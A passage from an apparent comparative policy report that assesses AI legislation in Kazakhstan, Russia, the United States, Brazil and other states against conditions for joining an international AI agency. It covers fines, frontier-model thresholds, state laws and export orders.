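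Vietnam's Decree No. 174 of 2026 raises fines in telecommunications and information technology, including for fake news and other online violations, as Hạo Thiên reports in *Compared to the old regulations*. Fines for fake news would not let the ministry punish a provider for failing to classify a system or notify the ministry of it. Unless Vietnam also has fines for those breaches, it should fail the requirement. Lacking them would be a bigger gap than South Korea's grace period, which only suspends an existing power to fine.

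The act gives victims a strong claim for compensation. If a high-risk system causes damage, the deployer must pay even if it followed every rule, and may then recover money from the provider or developer if their contract allows it. This liability could make companies more careful, but it does not satisfy the supervision condition, which requires an authority that can investigate before an accident happens.

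### Kazakhstan's AI law

President Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's AI law on 17 November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law “On Artificial Intelligence”*. The law requires owners of AI systems to manage risks throughout each system's life, update their risk assessment at least once a year, keep documentation and protect the system against unauthorised access.

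The English translation, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains seven bans. Nobody in Kazakhstan may create or operate an AI system that can do any of the following:

- manipulate people into harmful decisions
- exploit a person's age, disability or social position to cause harm
- score people on their social behaviour, unless another law allows it
- collect personal data illegally
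- use biometric data to infer race, religion or political views in order to discriminate
- detect a person's emotions without consent, unless another law allows it
- produce or spread output that Kazakh law prohibits

Several of these resemble the EU's bans, but the exceptions give the state wide discretion. Comparitech mentions reports that the authorities use facial recognition to monitor activists.

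Kazakhstan clearly passes the duties condition. Anyone who distributes realistic AI-generated content must include a machine-readable mark and a warning that people can notice. Companies that use AI to produce goods or services must also tell their customers.

The law sorts AI systems into three risk classes (minimal, medium and high) according to what would happen if the system broke down or stopped working. An AI system that runs a power grid would be high-risk because its failure could cause an emergency. A chatbot that reliably helps criminals write malicious software might count as minimal-risk, because little would happen if someone switched it off. The system's owner also chooses its class. These classes could help protect infrastructure, but they are a poor way to identify the models that an AI agency would worry about.

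Kazakhstan's law also classifies systems by autonomy, which comes closer to meeting the frontier-model condition. The most autonomous class covers systems whose decisions people cannot correct or cancel. But the law leaves the rules for building and running these systems to other laws and sets no duties specific to highly capable models, so Kazakhstan fails the condition.

Kazakhstan's law also fails the permission condition, because an owner can launch a high-risk system without an audit. The audit, which examines the training data and looks for banned functions, is only for owners who apply to join an official list of trusted systems. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan introduces mandatory audits for high-risk AI systems* could give the impression that the state checks every high-risk system.

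### Small fines that mostly follow harm

Kazakhstan's AI law gives control and supervisory functions to an "authorised body", the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, which the president created in September 2025. A companion law added fines to the administrative code, in Article 641-1, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*.

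The fines are set in monthly calculation indices, a unit worth 4,325 tenge in 2026. According to ismet.kz, the fine for a first missing label is 15 units for an individual and 100 for a large company. The large company's fine comes to 432,500 tenge, or less than $1,000. Fines rise for a repeat offence within a year, and the authorities can in some cases suspend or ban the system. Kinstellar's *The Year Of Digitalisation And AI In Kazakhstan* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 200 units, less than a tenth of South Korea's modest maximum.

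Owners are also liable for failing to manage the risks of a high-risk system, but only if this leads to harm such as injury, discrimination or the spread of false information. If a company skips its yearly risk review and no harm results, Article 641-1 provides no fine. Kazakhstan passes the supervision condition because the ministry has powers over some of the duties. Those powers would be too narrow for an agency that wanted regulators to step in before an accident. This limit is written into the law, unlike South Korea's grace period.

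The ministry has issued several of the detailed rules. Morrison Foerster lists three orders from April 2026, which define what counts as an AI system, set up the trusted lists and regulate machine-readable marks. A fourth, from August, governs a national platform where developers can build and test models. The law also requires the ministry to specify what documentation owners must keep, but Morrison Foerster lists no order on this, so owners may still be unsure how to comply.

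Under one clause, treaties that Kazakhstan has ratified take precedence over its AI law, which would make it easier for the country to join an AI agency. If the agency's treaty contained a clear rule that conflicted with the law, the treaty would prevail without an amendment to the law. Kazakhstan would still have to legislate for anything the law lacks, such as duties for frontier developers and larger fines.

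### Russia's law on large foundation models

The first version of Russia's act would have regulated the whole AI market, and a presidential council on civil legislation criticised it, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By June 2026 the government had cut the bill to 13 articles and refocused it on supporting major Russian models, as www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported. The drafters dropped a category of "trusted" models and detailed rules on liability for harm.

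The State Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, passed the bill on 8 July. President Putin signed it, and the official portal published it on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). It is now Federal Law No. 243-FZ.

The law covers large foundation models, which it defines as models that can be used for many different tasks, serve as a basis for other software and have at least one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). This threshold is very low. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released models with about a thousand times as many parameters. Training computation is commonly estimated at six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or part of a word in the training data), so training a one-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take about 6×10^21 FLOP. Even the MIRI draft, the strictest of the proposals,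 would not require monitoring of a training run that size.

Most of the law concerns two official categories of Russian model, "sovereign" and "national". Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) compares them:

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A Russian company under Russian control | The same |
| Location | Russian-owned data centres in Russia answer users' requests and store the data | The same |
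| Content | The model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | The same |
| Development | The Russian developer carries out every stage | The Russian developer determines the model's main characteristics |
| Components | The developer can reproduce the whole process, including training | The developer may use open-source components, including foreign ones |

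Almost all of Russia's major AI systems rely on foreign models, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). The national category matters because a strict sovereign category alone would have left the government with little to support.

### What applies in Russia before March 2027

Only the law's general and organisational provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. These include the division of powers between the president, the government, the central bank and other bodies. Companies' duties start later, as sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) explains:

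| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | General and organisational provisions take effect |
| 1 March 2027 | Rules on sovereign and national models, labelling, copyright and notices to users take effect |
| 1 September 2032 | An exemption ends for other models that were already in use by March 2027 in sectors the government reserves for Russian models |

Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reported that the law requires labels on AI-generated audio and visual content. The law firms sl.legal and Pepeliaev Group say that labelling is optional for users, but that owners of large models must let them embed a warning and online platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let them add one when they post. The law firms' account is more detailed and probably correct.

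From March 2027, developers of sovereign and national models must also secure their models, write rules for operating them, and keep enough technical documentation for someone to judge whether a model is safe. Other developers of large models do not have these duties, so a company with a far more capable model could avoid them by not seeking sovereign or national status for it.

As of 3 August, the authorities had set no specific penalties, and the resolution that would make the Ministry of Digital Development the main regulator was still a draft. Even if the government has since adopted it, there are hardly any duties for companies that the ministry could supervise yet.

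Russia therefore passes the statute condition and fails the other four that a state can currently meet. In March 2027 it should pass the duties condition, since the labelling functions and notices to users are specific to AI. It will pass the supervision condition only once an authority can penalise companies that neglect these duties. The duties for sovereign and national developers depend on a developer's status rather than on what its model can do, so they only slightly resemble frontier rules.

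### An AI act as industrial policy

Russia's law shows that an AI act can be more about industrial control than safety. Developers that meet its requirements for Russian ownership, Russian data centres and approved values get access to state data and may train on lawfully acquired or freely accessible copyrighted works without asking the owners. The government can require certain sectors, such as its own information systems, to use only sovereign or national models. A model can qualify as sovereign or national without its developer showing that it would refuse to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

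The Russian bill's explanatory note lists protecting people and the state among its aims, alongside technological independence and faster development. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told reporters that it was important to "give Russian AI its own color" and encourage its use in critical fields.

State control could still be useful to an AI agency. The Russian government will know who owns a sovereign model and where it runs. The developer must be able to reproduce the training process, which would help an inspector check what the company had done. A ministry with this much influence over developers could also impose an international standard quickly. But it would have to choose to do so, and the law doesn't require it to look for dangerous capabilities.

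The reserved sectors could also conflict with an agency's trade rules. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, certification would give a state market access, but Russia could exclude a model from a reserved sector because it is foreign, however strict the AI law in the developer's home state. This power would not satisfy the trade condition, and certified states might reasonably ask Russia to give it up.

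For now, Russia passes the statute condition, which China fails, with a law that asks almost nothing of companies.

### El Salvador and Peru

El Salvador's parliament passed an AI promotion law in February 2025 that created a National Artificial Intelligence Agency (ANIA). The law does not list unacceptable practices, according to Comparitech. Claudia Ortiz, a member of parliament, pointed out that only one provision deals with the ethical use of AI.

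ANIA can issue technical and security criteria, but Comparitech found it unclear whether the agency had done so for facial recognition, which the government already uses in surveillance cameras. Unless ANIA has issued binding rules for companies, El Salvador meets the statute condition but fails the other four, much as Japan and Taiwan do.

Peru has the oldest act of the five, Law No. 31814 of July 2023, which came a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. The law is short and mostly declares the promotion of AI to be in the national interest. The important text for companies is a regulation the government issued in September 2025, which took effect in January 2026. It bans certain uses, such as deceptive manipulation, and requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk uses. It applies to private companies in stages over several years, depending on their sector.

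Peru probably meets the duties condition because of the bans, even though many companies are still in a transition period. It probably fails on supervision, because the regulation gives responsibility to a secretariat in the prime minister's office but does not appear to create fines for breaking the AI rules. Penalties would have to come from bodies that enforce other laws, such as data protection. Peru has no special duties for frontier developers and does not require a filing before release.

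### Results and the search for further acts

| Condition | Vietnam | Kazakhstan | Russia | El Salvador | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Duties | Passes | Passes | Fails until March 2027 | Fails | Probably passes |
| Supervision | Doubtful | Passes | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |
| Frontier-model | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
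| Permission | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Some of these states have also signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, but that has no effect on their results.

These five states, the EU's 27 members, South Korea and Japan make at least 34 UN members that meet the statute condition. Norway would be the 35th if its law implementing the EU's AI Act is in force. Taiwan also has an act but is not a UN member.

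The true number could be higher, because no complete register of AI acts exists. IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, last updated in January 2026, covers 29 jurisdictions and leaves out Kazakhstan, Russia and El Salvador. Comparitech covers far more countries and counted 33 with comprehensive AI legislation in early 2026, six of them outside the EU. That count came before Russia's act and appears to include China, which has binding rules but no AI act. Comparitech also found 47 countries working on national AI legislation. One of these, particularly a smaller state in Africa, Latin America or the Gulf, could have passed one since then without attracting much attention abroad.

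A second difficulty is deciding which laws count. Some states put AI rules into a broader digital code. Kazakhstan has such a code in addition to its AI law. The code, in force since July 2026, lets people ask for a human review of certain fully automated decisions. Neighbouring Kyrgyzstan also has a digital code with provisions on AI. These codes are not AI acts, because their main subject is digital technology in general. Their AI provisions could still help a state meet the duties condition, but an agency would have to read each code to find out.

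## The United States, which has state laws but no federal AI act

The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build many of the world's most capable models, but it has no general federal AI act. Congress had not enacted one by 1 September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), and none has become law since. The binding duties for frontier developers come from California law. New York and Illinois will add their own in January 2027. The federal government has started to influence when companies release their strongest models, but no statute sets out how it should do so.

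Congress has passed some narrower laws. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 coordinates federal research and places no duties on companies. It is part of an annual defence law, so, like the AI provisions of Kyrgyzstan's digital code, it isn't an AI act. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-generated ones. The same duty covers ordinary photographs, so the act isn't specific to AI.

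### Bills in Congress

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft, called the Great American AI Act, would also require the leading developers to be audited twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

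The main bill now is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Scott Franklin, another Republican, proposed on 23 July with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules.

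Anthropic also wrote a bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

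McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI in September but expected no quick result. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

If the FRONTIER Act passed as its sponsors describe it, the United States would meet the statute, duties and frontier-model conditions, and probably the supervision condition. It might still fail the permission condition, because audits and incident reports are not the same as a filing before release.

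### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all require developers to publish a safety framework, with redactions for sensitive information. In the framework, the developer explains how it assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk and protects the model from theft. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out where the three laws differ.

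| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From the start of 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit or evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Required |
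| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

The annual audits in Illinois start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The main duties in California and New York apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue of at least $500 million. South Korea uses the same computing threshold. In May 2026 Epoch AI tracked only three models above it, all from xAI or OpenAI, though the true number is probably higher.

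Because of the revenue threshold, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a model above 10^26 FLOP without having to publish a framework. The European Union's AI Act has no such exemption. It also lets the Commission designate a model below the computing threshold, which state officials cannot do.

The state laws also cover fewer dangers than the EU's. They deal with catastrophes that cause roughly more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These catastrophes must involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks carried out by a model with little human control, or loss of control over the model. The EU's code of practice also covers risks to society such as large-scale manipulation.

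California's act is clearer than the EU's on models that are never released to the public. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Chinese rules for generative AI exclude unreleased models, and lawyers disagree about how far the EU's duties apply to them.

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are far below the EU's maximum but well above South Korea's.

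Stricter proposals have mostly failed. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and data-centre operators to check who their customers were. The customer checks resemble the licence conditions that Trager and colleagues want for data centres. Lawmakers in California and New York also removed mandatory outside evaluations from their bills before finalising them.

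### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants Congress to replace state AI laws with one light national framework. In 2025 Congress considered, then dropped, a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation as part of a large budget bill. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal law that would override existing and future state laws.

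None of this has removed the three frontier laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress would have to override it, or a court would have to strike it down.

The states prepared for a federal law by writing equivalence clauses, which allow developers to follow a federal standard instead of the state's. The responsible state agency must identify a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state rule. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard, after which breaking that standard also violates state law.

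The clauses in the California and New York laws allow federal standards to replace only the state rules on incident reports. The Illinois clause also covers rules on safety frameworks and audits. Morrison Foerster expects these clauses to make courts less likely to find that a future federal law has displaced the state laws by implication, although Congress could still expressly override those laws.

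If a federal department adopted an AI agency's rule on reporting incidents, even only as guidance, these clauses would let all three states accept it without amending their laws. The agency's rule would not be enough on its own, because the clauses apply to federal standards.

### Whether state laws can meet a national requirement

A law requirement is meant to impose enforceable duties on the developers of dangerous models, and California has largely done this for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Moving to Texas would probably not exempt them from the law if they still offered their models to Californians, and few would give up a market of nearly 40 million people to avoid publishing a framework.

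CSIS found the same four duties in every law and framework it compared, including the EU's code of practice: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. An agency that accepted the EU's duties would find it hard to reject California's, except over their higher thresholds.

The federal government, which would join the agency, does not control these laws. California's legislature could repeal SB 53 next year, and the United States would then stop complying without any federal decision. The president cannot order California's attorney general to open a case, and the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot force state officials to carry out a federal programme. A federal promise to enforce the agency's standards through the states would therefore depend on the states' willingness to cooperate.

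California's AI law is currently more at risk from the federal government than from California itself. To count the United States as compliant, the agency would have to accept that law as proof, even though the federal government has set up a task force to challenge such state laws.

Certifying California alone, as an agency might certify Taiwan, would not solve this. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires Congress to consent to their other agreements with foreign powers. Unlike Taiwan, California also has no customs border of its own. Goods and software move freely between California and Texas, so other countries could hardly ban AI products from Texas while admitting them from California.

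State laws should therefore count only if a federal act backs them. The act could be short. It might make California's duties the national minimum and allow Congress to replace them only with rules at least as strict. Without such an act, the agency would be admitting the United States with no assurance from the federal government that the duties would last.

### Early access and an export order

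Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, led the federal government to take a role in model releases. The White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable systems before release. A draft order would have given officials 90 days of access to a model, and critics feared that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, according to Lawfare. Twelve days later the president signed a version that shortened the access period to 30 days.

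This became Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), published on 2 June. It requires federal agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

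The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It creates no rights enforceable in court.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but it considered the bypass minor. Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of American export control powers of this kind.

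Commerce dropped the restriction on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said it was limiting the release at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

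### Whether executive practice counts as law

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. Conner had made the case more fully in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes President Trump. Conner argues that no single step created a licence, but that together the steps let the administration decide which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Developers have seen what happened to Anthropic, so they treat the administration's requests as orders.

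This fairly describes how the companies behaved in June and July. The government in effect had two models taken offline worldwide, a much stronger intervention than the European Commission's requests for information. If an agency judges China's filing system by what companies must do in practice, it might seem unfair to judge the United States by the text of the executive order.

But in China, a company that offers a public chatbot without filing it breaks a published ministry rule that applies to all its competitors as well. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, it would have broken no such rule, but it would have risked a letter from the Commerce Department like the one Anthropic received. Axios called the administration's approach a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

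According to the Center for American Progress, the government finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In mid-October, Conner still listed basic open questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An international agency could not certify the framework without seeing its rules. If the framework restricts such sharing, it could also keep the agency's experts from testing American models.

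The legal basis for stronger action is uncertain too. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without an existing statutory power or a new act of Congress, and the courts would quickly have stopped it from trying. The order to Anthropic did cite a statute, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses in it:

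- One of the provisions that Commerce cited deals with military intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere.
- The rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner as an export, but someone who types a question into a chatbot never sees the model's code or its parameters.
- The department has traditionally treated cloud computing, which works in a similar way, as a service outside these rules.

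Commerce could respond that access to a model gives away part of the technology, because foreign companies use the model's replies to train copies of it. This argument is doubtful, according to the essay, because the rules exclude ordinary finished software from this kind of control even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds, but Commerce withdrew the restriction a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

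A president can also revoke an executive order in a day. A new president will take office in January 2029 at the latest and could keep the framework, publish it or abandon it. The American government could also stop asking for early access without changing any document, whereas China's ministries have to issue a new rule when they change policy.

Executive practice of this kind should not count as law, although published regulations from a federal department would meet the duties condition if they bound companies nationwide. Congress could turn the practice into law by giving a department the power to delay a dangerous release, with published criteria and an appeal to the courts. Some critics of what happened in June accept part of this idea. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models under a transparent statutory process, and Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary one.

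### Results for the United States

The strict results below count only published national law. The generous ones also count state laws, the federal research act of 2020 and the administration's practice.

| Condition | Strict result | Generous result | Basis of the generous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Fails | Passes | The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 |
| Duties | Fails | Passes | State laws that cover the main developers |
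| Supervision | Fails | Passes | The powers of California's attorney general |
| Frontier-model | Fails | Passes | California's SB 53 |
| Permission | Fails | Passes | Early access and government clearance in practice |

The count should use the strict results, because a requirement for national law has little point if laws that the national government opposes can satisfy it. Still, the United States fails some conditions more clearly than others. It comes close to meeting the frontier-model condition, since state laws already impose real duties on its largest developers and only a federal guarantee is missing. It passes the statute condition on a technicality, though Japan and Taiwan pass with acts that also require very little of companies.

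The United States falls short most clearly on the permission condition. California requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day of release, but not to file it with the state first. At the federal level, the government would have to argue that its framework is mandatory, even though the order behind it states that it is not.

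## Brazil, Britain, India and other states with bills or voluntary rules

Of the states without an AI act, Brazil is one of the closest to passing one. Its Senate approved a comprehensive bill two years ago, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has not yet voted on it. Other governments have let their bills lapse or decided that existing law is enough. Britain is the hardest case to judge, because it has no AI act but runs one of the strongest public institutes for testing AI models.

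### Brazil's bill in the Chamber of Deputies

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill, PL 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024. Like the EU's AI Act, it sorts AI systems by risk and adds separate duties for general-purpose models.

| Part of the bill | What the Senate's text provides |
|---|---|
| Excessive risk | Bans systems that exploit vulnerable people, predict crimes from someone's personality or score people's social behaviour for public authorities; also bans autonomous weapons and, with exceptions, live biometric identification in public places |
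| High risk | Requires testing, documentation, human oversight and impact assessments for uses such as hiring, school admissions, medical diagnosis and driverless vehicles |
| General-purpose models | Requires developers to assess their models' risks and, if a model poses systemic risk, to document their tests and any remaining dangers before release |
| Authority | Puts the data protection authority, ANPD, in charge of coordinating the regulators of individual industries |
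| Penalties | Allows fines of up to 2% of a group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation, and lets authorities suspend a system |

If this text became law, Brazil would meet the statute, duties and supervision conditions, and probably the frontier-model condition. It would probably fail the permission condition, because developers would have to document their tests but not file them and wait for approval. The maximum fine is several hundred times South Korea's.

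The Chamber has repeatedly postponed its vote. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting their version and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The deputy responsible for the text, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). Motta had a practical reason to consult the senators, because they will make the final decision on any changes the Chamber makes.

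By July, Congress had postponed the vote on Brazil's AI bill until after the October elections (Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026)). In November the bill was still not law. One of its most disputed parts would make AI developers pay the owners of copyrighted works. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) examines how this duty would affect news publishers. On 3 December the Chamber passed a different major technology bill, on competition in digital markets (Brasil de Fato's *Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais* (2026)).

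Brazil's PL 2338/2023 should survive the change of legislature in early 2027, because the Chamber's rules exempt bills from the Senate from the usual shelving of pending bills. The American FRONTIER Act has no such protection. Under the Brazilian Senate's text, the bans and the general-purpose duties start about six months after publication, and most other duties after two years. Even if the Chamber passed the bill this December, the bans and general-purpose duties would not apply until mid-2027.

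A narrower bill could also give Brazil an AI act. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that in June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of consumers who deal with AI, including human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination. The bill would satisfy the statute condition if it became law, though it has little to do with frontier models.

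Brazil's electoral court already has binding rules on AI in campaigns, including a ban on deepfakes. The rules are national and specific to AI, but they regulate campaigning and barely cover how companies develop or sell AI. They are therefore a weak basis for meeting the duties condition.

### Bills at earlier stages

Several other states have draft laws, many influenced by the EU's AI Act. The bills' stages given below are mostly as of 2024 or 2025, and some bills may have advanced or lapsed since.

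| State | Latest known stage |
|---|---|
| Chile | The lower house passed a risk-based bill in 2025 and sent it to the Senate |
| Colombia | The government introduced a risk-based bill in July 2025 |
| Argentina | Congress began debating a risk-based bill in August 2024 |
| Turkey | A short bill with large fines reached parliament in June 2024 |
| Philippines | Members of both houses have introduced competing bills |
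| Malaysia | The government was drafting a bill that it planned to bring to parliament in 2026 |
| Thailand | Officials consulted the public on draft principles for a law in 2025 |
| Indonesia | The government was drafting a presidential regulation |

Chile's bill was furthest along, since one house had approved it. Malaysia could have changed its position most easily, because a government with a majority can pass its own bill within months.

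Indonesia's planned presidential regulation isn't an act of the legislature, so Indonesia would still fail the statute condition. But binding rules for companies would count towards the duties condition, as China's do.

It is also hard to predict from a bill when a law will follow. According to IAPP, Argentina's Congress had a second AI bill by August 2025, on personal data in AI systems, while the first was still pending. An agency that gave credit for pending bills would reward governments for announcing legislation, some of which would never pass, as happened in Canada.

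### Canada and Australia

Canada nearly became one of the first countries with an AI act. In June 2022 its government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for the most serious offences. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. Critics also objected that the ministry responsible for promoting the AI industry would have regulated it.

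C-27 died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. The next government appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said he would not bring AIDA back in its old form and wanted to focus on economic benefits and privacy. Canada has had a voluntary code for developers of generative AI since 2023. According to Buza and Taha, it issued a joint statement with the EU on AI safety and governance in October 2026, but such statements place no duties on companies.

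Australia has not produced an AI bill. In 2024 its industry department published a voluntary safety standard with ten "guardrails", including testing and transparency, and proposed making guardrails mandatory for high-risk uses. That November a parliamentary committee recommended a dedicated AI law for the whole economy, with an independent regulator. According to IAPP, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, then warned against regulating too much. The government sided with the commission, and its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on existing laws and a new AI safety institute.

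Australia has one general law and one bill that affect AI companies, but neither is an AI act. The amended Privacy Act requires organisations to disclose when they use automated decisions. The Digital Duty of Care Bill, which the government introduced in October 2026, would cover online services.

Both governments spent years on AI legislation and then decided against it. Canada would probably be the easier of the two to bring into an AI agency, because its officials have already drafted a law with duties and penalties that they could revise.

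### Governments that prefer existing law

India, Singapore, Israel and Switzerland have each considered a general AI act and chosen another approach instead. Their reasons differ, and only some would still apply if an agency required its members to have AI legislation.

India's government argued in guidelines published in November 2025 that existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime already cover many of AI's risks, and that India should fill specific gaps instead of writing a separate AI law now. One of the guidelines' principles is to favour innovation over restraint when other things are equal. India hopes to use AI to expand health care and education for its 1.4 billion people, and holding AI back would delay those benefits.

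India has since filled one of the gaps, on deepfakes. In February 2026 the electronics ministry amended its rules for online services. These services must now label realistic AI-generated audio, images and video, and large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic. Since a ministry's rules are enough, India probably passes the duties condition even though it has no AI act. Supervision is weaker. A platform that ignores the rules can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post, but this is not the same as having an authority that can inspect and fine AI developers. India fails the frontier-model and permission conditions.

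Singapore's government says it wants to understand AI before making binding general rules. For now, it publishes detailed frameworks, including one for generative AI and another for AI agents, and offers companies a testing toolkit called AI Verify. As a city-state, Singapore has less power than the EU to make foreign developers follow its rules, so it has good reason to make its frameworks compatible with other countries' standards. That would make it quick to adopt an agency's standards, but the law does not currently require companies to follow the frameworks.

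Israel's 2023 policy makes each regulator responsible for AI in its own industry and recommends flexible tools, such as standards and self-regulation, over a broad law. The government is concerned that general rules would suit a fast-changing technology badly and burden its start-ups. Switzerland's national government, the Federal Council, decided in February 2025 to amend existing laws, mostly industry by industry, and asked officials for a draft by the end of 2026. Even if the Swiss parliament adopts the changes, they might not include a law whose main subject is AI, so Switzerland could impose legal duties and still fail the statute condition.

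The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia rely mainly on strategies and ethical principles. Both want to attract data centres and foreign AI companies, and both present light, adaptable rules as an advantage for investors. The Dubai International Financial Centre has binding rules on personal data in autonomous systems, but they apply only inside that zone, so they do not count as national law. Because both countries are large importers of chips, they are among the states with the most to gain from passing a law quickly, and both governments can legislate by decree.

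The arguments from India and Israel, like Japan's case for existing law, are much less convincing for frontier models than for ordinary uses of AI. No health or banking regulator is responsible for checking whether a general-purpose model can help someone build a biological weapon.

### Africa and small island states

Many governments have at most a national AI strategy, a document that sets goals for research, skills and public services but does not bind companies. Mauritius published one in 2018 and Kenya in 2025, and the African Union adopted a continental strategy in July 2024.

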